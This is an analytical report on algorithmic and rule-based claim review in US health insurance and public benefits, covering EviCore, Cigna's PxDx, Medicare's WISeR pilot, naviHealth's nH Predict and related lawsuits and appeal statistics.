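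The available denial rates don't show whether changing the threshold affects denials. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish their rates, EviCore has denied almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. The rate for Medicare Advantage, the private insurers' alternative to traditional Medicare, was about 7% in 2022. But EviCore specialises in expensive procedures that insurers suspect of overuse, so one would expect its rate to be higher. A comparison of one client's denials just before and after a threshold change would be a better test, but ProPublica's account doesn't include one.

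Reviews can also reduce spending without a denial. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes, that requests had fallen by 16% for radiology scans and 38% for heart scans in just over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", in which doctors make fewer inappropriate requests because they know that someone is checking. Cigna says doctors have learned the latest evidence, while doctors say some of them have given up on legitimate requests. The denial rate doesn't include requests that were never made, whatever the reason. Vermont defended EviCore's recommendations as sound but later stopped requiring prior authorization for these scans.

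A procedure's price can be a poor guide to how much a refusal matters to the patient. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination, which generally costs about $3,500, for a 61-year-old Ohio man who was short of breath and whose heart was pumping poorly. The company later approved a stress test costing about $315, and the man died of cardiac arrest roughly 36 hours after having it. Of the four cardiology experts ProPublica asked about the case, three thought the catheter examination was appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test. ProPublica's account doesn't show whether a changed threshold had sent his request to review.

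### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna used a cruder system, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), to decide whether to pay for some tests and treatments that patients had already received. It uses a fixed list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each procedure, with no learned score or threshold. The software pays a claim if the diagnosis matches the list and otherwise sends it to a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors were signing off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

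Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, explained that refusing a claim normally involved a nurse and a medical director, so Cigna saved money by paying for a cheap test even if it thought it didn't owe the money. Former executives said a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made those claims cheap to refuse, but in practice the doctor only signs off on the list's result. Doctors who don't open the file will miss nearly all of the list's mistakes, so their review prevents almost no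 losses.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a denial. Cigna added the test, though it had acknowledged in the presentation that patients might face higher costs and "a negative customer experience".

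A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that was true of the 300,000 denials in 2022, about 285,000 were never appealed, whether or not they were right. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, tried to judge the error rate from another part of Cigna's business. In a letter to the company, described by ProPublica, she noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of those appeals. That comparison may overstate the error rate for PxDx, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and the two systems handle different services.

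Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, did appeal. Cigna gave no specific medical reason when it first refused to pay for the $350 blood test that showed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although his doctor had used the test to find the deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

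Cigna disputes much of this account. It told reporters that it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* summarises the company's fullest public explanation, from July 2023. Cigna said that PxDx covered about 50 common, low-cost services and sped up payment for correctly coded claims. Doctors reviewed other claims individually, no more than 50 at a time. According to Cigna, denials didn't stop care because patients had already been treated, and most patients faced no extra cost. The company also said that its doctors had no incentive to deny claims.

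Cigna said that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of its total claims, which could be true even if ProPublica's figures are right. At 300,000 denials every two months, Cigna would issue 1.8 million a year, which is less than 1% if it handles more than 180 million claims a year. With 18 million members, that would be about ten claims per person. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is harder to reconcile with individual review, since a doctor working at that speed would finish a batch of 50 in a minute. Cigna didn't respond to detailed questions about the figures.

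Cigna's claim that PxDx isn't AI is better supported. In KFF Health News' *AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*, a spokesperson described it as simple software for low-cost tests and treatments, which matches the former employees' descriptions. But an insurer can deny a valid claim as easily with a list of rules as with a learned model, and whether a doctor read the file matters equally in both cases.

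Two Cigna members sued the company in California on July 24, 2023, alleging that it had used PxDx to deny them coverage. On October 30, 2026, a group of members asked the federal court to approve a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case, according to the legal news service Law360 (Hoff, 2026). Some of those people may have had claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, so the size of the proposed class doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

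### UnitedHealthcare's machine-assisted authorization

Muney said that before he joined Cigna, his group at UnitedHealthcare built a similar system for denying claims in bulk. UnitedHealthcare didn't directly say whether it still used one. It later drew attention for a different kind of automation, used in prior authorization for Medicare Advantage members.

On October 17, 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how large Medicare Advantage insurers handled post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving the hospital. According to CEPR, a Washington think tank, the report quoted internal documents in which UnitedHealthcare praised what it called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization. It was separate from nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need such care.

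The subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate doubled while the company was automating parts of its process, but the increase may have happened because the patients changed or the company became stricter in other ways. Separating these causes would require comparing similar requests that did and didn't go through the new system.

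At a meeting in March 2022, CVS, which owns Aetna, discussed requiring fewer prior authorizations and concluded that the financial losses would be "too large to move forward". This proves only that CVS counted on prior authorization to reduce its spending and weighed that when deciding how much to require, but CEPR takes it as proof that insurers designed these systems to deny care. The subcommittee also drew a stronger conclusion, accusing the insurers of replacing judgments about medical need with calculations about financial gain, as quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*.

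### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. The pilot initially covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. CMS chose services it considered prone to waste or fraud, and spending on at least one of them, skin substitutes, looked suspicious. Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

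CMS assigned one technology company to each state. A doctor can request prior authorization from that company, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. A doctor who treats first risks providing a service that Medicare won't pay for.

The vendors say that their software can approve requests but never refuse them. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, said this about the company's computers in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's coverage criteria before the vendor refuses it. The vendor can also dismiss a request without considering medical need, for instance because the patient's Medicare number is missing. A dismissal isn't officially a denial,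 but the doctor has to submit a new request.

Vendors earn money only from refusals that stand. The payment for each one is

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is Medicare's average local spending on the service and related items, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for that service that Medicare was already denying on medical grounds in 2025. For a hypothetical service with a $1,000 benchmark and a 10% discount, a vendor earns nothing for each approval. It earns $225 for each refusal if its quality score is good, or $202.50 if its score is the worst possible.

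Before the pilot, a CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that vendors "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates". The formula contains no denial rate, but vendors receive another payment for each additional refusal that stands. CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot.

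CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other rules counter this incentive. It cites its audits, the required clinical review and doctors' right to resubmit a request as often as they like. Vendors must pay for reviewing those resubmissions, and they lose their payment if a refusal is overturned. CMS can also withhold money from a vendor that performs badly or remove it from the pilot.

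These rules make wrongful refusals less profitable, but not necessarily unprofitable. Suppose the vendor in the example refuses a valid request. If the doctor gives up, the vendor earns $225. If the doctor resubmits once and succeeds, the vendor earns nothing and spends, say, $50 on the second review. On these figures, wrongful refusals make money on average unless doctors get more than about 82% of them reversed. The risk of losing the contract could still deter a vendor that expects CMS to notice.

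The denial figures published so far are incomplete. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes how the pilot uses AI, sued CMS and obtained internal records. The records show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Washington's vendor Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved.

In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, about 58% of those not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later. These requests all took longer to approve, but some may have passed only because the doctor added a missing document, not because the vendor had made a mistake.

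EFF's legal complaint compared Texas with Medicare Advantage plans, which approve about 92% of prior authorization requests, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The comparison isn't fair, because Medicare Advantage plans require authorization for a much wider range of care, while CMS picked the WISeR services for suspected overuse. Humata's figure, which Friese gave in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supported approval. That figure excludes every request that Humata thought unsupported, which is where any wrongful refusals would be.

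Delays have been easier to document. CMS expects an answer within three days, but its records include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Nearly 100 patients at one university's medical system in Washington were waiting for back injections earlier in the year because of the pilot, according to a senator's report cited by CBS News. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* reports that the company's average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. That is an improvement, but a faster answer helps a patient less if it wrongly refuses care.

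Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, planned a class-wide override in patients' favour. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. CMS had refused to delay the start, and Innovaccer said it had no other option. Approving every request would have been equivalent to setting the threshold at zero. Patients would have been spared wrongful refusals, but any unnecessary treatment the pilot was meant to stop would also have been approved. Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals, so the payment formula can't explain its choice.

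Automatic approval doesn't help much if another part of the system delays the paperwork. Doctors in Ohio complained in March of long waits, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number, which doctors need to schedule the procedure and get paid.

CMS has since introduced a more selective override, which exempts doctors with good records from review. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* puts the qualifying standard at an average approval rate of 80% or higher, whereas National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) puts it at 90% on at least ten requests. Doctors keep the exemption for at least a year, during which the vendor can ask for documents up to ten times to check that they still qualify. The vendor helps run these checks but can't earn money from refusing an exempt doctor's requests, so it has a financial reason to want fewer exemptions.

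The pilot's largest measured effect so far is on how much treatment patients receive. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, using a database of more than 310 million patient records. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states in the first six months, and the other covered services fell by 19.5%. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that Medicare had considered including but left out. A general decline in treatment is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

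For injections, the reduction shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Early technical problems may have caused part of the initial reduction, or doctors may have learned how to get requests approved. For the other services, the reduction barely changed, from 21% to 18%. Neprash said the study couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. As in Vermont, part of the reduction may come from requests that doctors never made, so counting refusals could miss some of the pilot's effect.

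CMS plans to add more services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delays and wrongful refusals could do much more harm with these services than with knee surgery for arthritis.

### Is sending a case to review the same as denying it?

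Where software can only approve requests or send them to review, insurers are right that AI never issues a denial. But reviewers can deny only the requests the software sends them, so the threshold for review can affect the denial rate. If the software sends 20% of requests to review and reviewers deny a quarter of those, the denial rate is 5%. If someone changes the threshold so that 40% go to review and reviewers deny the same proportion, the rate rises to 10%.

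Whether this harms patients depends partly on what would have happened without the change.

| Change | What happens without it | Chance of a denial |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer that reviews every request by hand adds automatic approval | A person reviews the request | Falls for requests the software approves |
| EviCore raises its threshold from 75% to 95% | Software approves requests scoring between the two | Rises for those requests |
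| Cigna adds the nerve test to PxDx | Cigna pays every claim for the test | Rises for diagnoses not on the list |
| Medicare introduces WISeR | Doctors provide the service without prior authorization | Rises for the covered services |

The change in the first row best supports the insurers' case. Even Stacie Sutter, the hospital-billing executive who criticises their use of AI, told TechTarget that an automated system for radiology requests returned answers within an hour and had a 92% success rate. The changes in the other three rows, however, expose some patients to a risk of denial they wouldn't have faced before.

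The argument also depends on how much the reviewer contributes. A doctor who reads the records and reaches an independent conclusion can approve a request that the software wrongly sent to review, although the patient has still had to wait. But when a doctor signs 50 denials in ten seconds, few mistakes can be corrected, so putting a claim in that queue is practically the same as denying it. PxDx shows that this can happen without AI, so an insurer's assurance that AI doesn't deny claims is little evidence that anyone has examined them.

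Software can also influence the reviewer by summarising the records or pointing out apparent problems. Some doctors in the WISeR states suspect that this has led to wrongful refusals. One told CBS News that a refusal discussed the middle of a patient's back when the request was for a neck injection. Another had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but received a refusal that cited numbness. Friese said he hadn't heard of any such AI errors at Humata. These examples show that a refusal can contradict the records even when a clinician has to confirm it, but they don't prove that AI was responsible, because a tired human reviewer could make the same mistakes.

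Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and reversal rates separately for requests that software sends to review and those it doesn't. If the software can only approve requests or send them to review, the second group has no denials, so the comparison would always make the software look good at picking out doubtful requests. An insurer could learn more by also sending reviewers a random sample of software-approved requests, without telling them which ones these were. If reviewers denied these at nearly the same rate as the others, a patient's chance of a denial would depend mostly on whether the software had sent the request to review.

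## What happens when staff are penalised for departing from the algorithm?

Case managers at naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage insurers, could ask for a patient to stay longer than an algorithm predicted. Former employees said they could lose their jobs for doing this too often. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described the system from internal documents and interviews with staff, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, denies using the algorithm to refuse care or rewarding staff for doing so. It has since renamed the business Home & Community Care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

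### How case managers used nH Predict

The algorithm, nH Predict, bases its predictions on past patients, not a fixed list of rules. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software looks for similar people among 6 million past patients, taking account of age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates how many hours of therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

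The case manager also collected the medical records and decided whether to ask for more days or recommend that payment stop. Only a naviHealth doctor could issue a denial. Overriding the algorithm therefore meant persuading the company to keep paying after the predicted date.

Several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding a patient's condition. One supported it because most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. The former employees objected that managers began to treat the predicted date as a deadline after UnitedHealth bought the company.

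The length of past stays is a doubtful guide to how much care a patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on family support and what the patient can afford. naviHealth says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If some of them left because their insurer stopped paying, their short stays would have lowered the predictions for later patients. The company could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

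### A target of 1%

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a group of patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. The 2023 figure also included patients who left early because they went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. These short stays offset longer ones, and the 2022 document didn't mention them, so the target may have tightened less than it appears.

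It still left very little room. The case manager for the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, the patients would have had 459 days in total, with a margin of less than five days. If one patient had needed ten more days, the total would have exceeded that margin unless others left early.

Chance alone could also put a case manager over the limit. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9%, and would exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time. For 27,000 patients, the standard deviation would be only 0.3%, so the total would almost never exceed the margin by chance. A 1% target might be reasonable for a whole company, but it is a poor test of one employee.

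A spokesperson told STAT that the target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. When case managers missed it, supervisors looked for the reasons. But the documents show that one case manager's goals for 2023 included the target, and a staff presentation showed case managers' monthly results against it.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said her managers at naviHealth held her to the target personally. The company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account supports the claim that missing the target had consequences, but it doesn't show that naviHealth fired anyone for that alone.

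Lynch also described a 78-year-old man who still couldn't climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch recalled the nursing home's director of rehabilitation answering that it wasn't yet safe for him to climb stairs. But Lynch said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay. A case manager can have good reason to disagree with the algorithm even when the insurer doesn't owe the patient more care.

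The clearest disputes involved patients who needed more days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. In 2021 case managers complained to one another that naviHealth's doctors had ended payment for such patients against their advice. A supervisor told staff that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read all the documents. The complaints came before the first target that STAT documented, so targets can't have been the only source of pressure to follow the algorithm.

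UnitedHealth said that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". That could be true of the final decision even if case managers were under pressure earlier. A doctor who relies on a case manager's recommendation may not know that the case manager recommended a denial to protect her own figures.

A Senate inquiry gives some support to STAT's reporting. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that its inquiry had documented ways in which insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations. The inquiry drew on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and the cautiously worded finding covers all three.

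### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

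The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined staff who departed from it. They cite STAT for both the 1% target and the discipline, so the complaint isn't independent evidence of either. They also go further than STAT by accusing the company of letting AI "wholly" determine patients' needs.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law took precedence over them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the company broke this promise, even without proving that the algorithm's predictions were inaccurate.

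On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence the plaintiffs wanted, with important exceptions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Documents on its design, purpose and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
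| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute care, and on the expected savings | The value, revenue and profits of the wider business |
| Investigations | Documents from government investigations of AI in post-acute care | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for people who make post-acute care recommendations, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records for every naviHealth employee |
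| Facilities | Policies for skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals |

The company must also identify the members of its AI Review Board and produce records of how they oversaw nH Predict. The staff records could show whether naviHealth punished employees for departing from the algorithm, and whether this began after it adopted the tool in July 2019. Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs will find it harder to measure how accurate the predictions were.

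The judge excluded the rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because UnitedHealth gave evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care doubled between 2020 and 2022, but that rate covers more than skilled nursing facilities. According to the senators' letter, the company's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone more than doubled in the two years after the purchase. The timing is suspicious, but naviHealth changed its training and management in those years as well as its use of the algorithm.

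The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the promised review. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argued that the company had known about this theory since 2023 and waited too long to raise the defence. By late September UnitedHealth had filed a new answer to the lawsuit, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

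Humana also used naviHealth, and its members sued it in Kentucky in December 2023 (*Barrows*). In August 2025 a judge let them pursue claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The fraud claim concerns Humana's alleged failure to tell members that it used AI in coverage decisions. Humana said in response to the lawsuit that only doctors issue its denials and that its tools help speed up approvals, STAT reported.

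That case is moving slowly too. The two sides were still exchanging documents in May 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026). By July they had jointly asked the court to change the timetable, which includes the deadline for seeking class certification. Neither court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment.

### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

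The best-known claim in the Minnesota case is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base it on their belief that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. The Humana plaintiffs make a similar claim, according to JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights*. The 90% figure is a reversal rate for appealed denials, so it is weak evidence of how often the unappealed denials were wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90 of the 200 wrongly denied patients appeal, compared with 10 of the other 800. If every appeal reaches the right result, the insurer reverses 90 of the 100 appealed denials, a rate of 90%, although only 20% of all its denials were wrong. If 100 patients chosen at random had appealed instead, the reversal rate would have been about 20%.

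Even the 20% leaves out every patient whose care the insurer approved, so it isn't the algorithm's error rate. If the 1,000 denials came from 10,000 requests, wrongful denials made up 2% of all decisions. nH Predict predicts a number of days of care, so a test of its accuracy would compare that number with the days of care patients needed.

The 90% reversal rate in the example would still be a good reason to investigate. Ninety patients had to appeal to get care they were owed, and another 110 never got it. The insurer could start by checking whether the successful appeals relied on information that its first reviewers already had. If so, the reviewers could have avoided many of the errors by reading it better. If the appeals relied on new records from doctors, the insurer might need to ask for them sooner.

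The claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal is weaker. The plaintiffs' footnote leads to a KFF study of the 2021 public marketplaces for individual insurance, which didn't cover Medicare Advantage. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. That is more than 50 times the rate in the complaint, although most denials went unchallenged.

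### What the Medicare Advantage figures show

The best recent figures on nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The inspectors examined requests from June 2024 at 19 companies, which covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents these results alongside those for more intensive care. Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate gives the share of all denials that insurers eventually reversed.

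| Requested care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The reversal rate for skilled nursing facilities is more than twice that for rehabilitation hospitals, but the shares of all denials reversed are much closer. Comparing the three kinds of care by reversal rate alone would exaggerate their differences.

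If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the skilled nursing denials were wrong. The figure could be as high as 99%, because 82% of denials were never appealed. KFF points out that some reversals may not be admissions of error. When an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public star rating. So an insurer might prefer to approve a doubtful stay, especially if few patients appeal.

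A successful appeal doesn't undo the delay. An initial denial held up the requested care by five to six days on average, and many patients owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

The contractor naviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge treats that reversal rate as a sign of how often algorithms are wrong. LeadingAge represents nursing homes and other care providers, which earn money from the disputed stays.

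That argument is flawed because a reversal is not the same as an error, and the algorithm may have played no part in the June 2024 denials. The inspectors counted requests for admission, whereas the 1% target applied to patients already in a nursing home. One current and one former employee told STAT that naviHealth had also used nH Predict to screen admission requests but stopped in the summer of 2023, before those denials.

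Fixed rules may have had more influence on admissions. Until November 2023, naviHealth's nurses and therapists couldn't approve skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes, or for some patients with dementia or wounds. They had to send those requests to the company's doctors, who nearly always refused them, according to the same two employees. The company disputed this, saying it sent the cases to doctors because they were complex, and that it didn't know its denial rates.

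After an internal review, naviHealth gave its nurses and therapists more freedom to approve these requests. But seven months later, insurers and their contractors still refused 40% of requests from nursing-home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else. According to the senators' letter, naviHealth's denial rate for these residents was nearly 50% above that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. Removing a restriction on staff evidently didn't end the difference, although some residents may have needed less extra care because they already had nurses nearby.

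The senators also wrote that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. They suggested that the problem had persisted or worsened since 2022, when the company denied 12.6% of requests for these facilities. The denial rate in June 2024 was 12.9%, which gives no sign of improvement, but the increase is small and compares a single month with a full year.

Appeals over stays that insurers cut short can be even harder to interpret, because one patient may have to appeal several times. A former case manager told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could review the case again. A win might gain the patient three or four days before the next denial. The company said a second denial can follow a real change, such as a new wheelchair ramp at home, or a disagreement with the outside reviewer.

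Supervisors also told Lynch that her patients appealed too often. The company asked case managers to call patients and find out why they had appealed, which it said would help it improve its service. One former case manager refused to make the calls because she thought they were almost a threat. If such calls discourage patients from appealing, the number of appeals can fall even if decisions do not improve.

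### The case for limiting discretion

Insurers have good reasons to limit what staff can change. Two patients with the same injury and the same needs shouldn't get different lengths of stay because one has a more generous case manager or a more persistent relative. In the inspector general's review, insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between patients probably can't explain a range that wide.

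Nursing homes can have their own reasons to prolong a stay, and for decades some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need or never received. Patrick Connole reported that the insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Executives at UnitedHealth's Optum division said in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care. That supports the argument about cost, but the estimate came from the company and doesn't show how much of the lost care was unnecessary.

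The 1% target is a poor way to get consistency. The algorithm gives the same prediction for the same answers, but whether a case manager can ask for more time without missing the target depends on her other patients. With a margin of less than five days for 27 people, she has to decide who most deserves the extra time, which could create an opportunity for the favouritism the target was meant to reduce. Two identical patients could be treated differently because one case manager had several patients leave early that month and the other had none.

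The target also counts against a case manager only when a stay runs too long, and a stay that ends too soon helps her meet it. UnitedHealthcare has some reason to avoid early discharges, since it also pays when its members return to hospital, but an employee worried about her monthly figures doesn't share in what the company saves by avoiding readmissions.

Gary Bent, a retired professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth's denials and lost a third. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. His case shows why the length of a stay can't be the only measure of good care, though it doesn't prove that the denial caused his illness.

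Assessors in Australia use the Integrated Assessment Tool to work out how much aged care an older person needs, and they reportedly could not override the classification it computed. Such a ban is stricter than naviHealth's target, but it has some advantages. It blocks changes in both directions, and assessors don't have to ration a small allowance of extra care or risk their jobs by disagreeing.

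A ban on overrides improves consistency more than accuracy. If the questions miss something important about a person's needs, everyone with that problem gets the same wrong classification. An assessor who notices the error can only accept it or change an answer until the tool produces a better result. Changing answers would bring back discretion in a form that auditors can hardly detect, and some assessors would be more willing to do it than others.

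Both approaches also hide the algorithm's mistakes from the people who could fix them. If staff can't override it, or are afraid to, the records will show that they nearly always agreed with it. A manager could easily take that agreement as proof that the algorithm works.

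## What happened when agencies waived flags to pay faster?

In spring 2020, government agencies had to get money quickly to millions of people and businesses that had lost their income in the pandemic. Auditors later examined how two of these agencies handled their flags. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, relaxed its filing rules and removed a safeguard that its managers didn't fully understand. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) flagged nearly two million forgivable loans that lenders had already approved, then cleared most of them in bulk. Both agencies' flags came mainly from fixed rules, but the SBA also used a learned model to help decide which loans to clear.

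### California's emergency filing tool

EDD received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as in April 2019. Its software tried to file each online claim automatically by setting up the claim and sending the person a benefit estimate and a form to return for the first payment. If it found a problem, such as a name that didn't exactly match EDD's records, the claim waited for an employee. In the three months before the surge, the software filed only about 30% of online claims by itself, according to the California State Auditor's *EDD’s Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021).

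In March 2020 EDD introduced an emergency tool that applied looser rules to claims that might otherwise have gone to staff and tried to resolve them automatically. One of the rules it relaxed required people to have earned a minimum amount in wages. Congress had just created a separate benefit, with no such minimum, for self-employed people and others outside the ordinary programme. If someone listed no wages but said that COVID-19 had affected their work, the tool filed the claim under the new programme. This change followed the new law, but the programme was easy to defraud because self-employed people had no employer to confirm their work.

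By November the software was filing more than 90% of online claims, but the emergency tool explains only part of the increase.

| Period | Online claims filed automatically |
|---|---|
| Three months before the surge | About 30% |
| First six months of the surge, average | About 52% |
| Just before automated identity checks began in October 2020 | About 57% |
| November 2020 | More than 90% |

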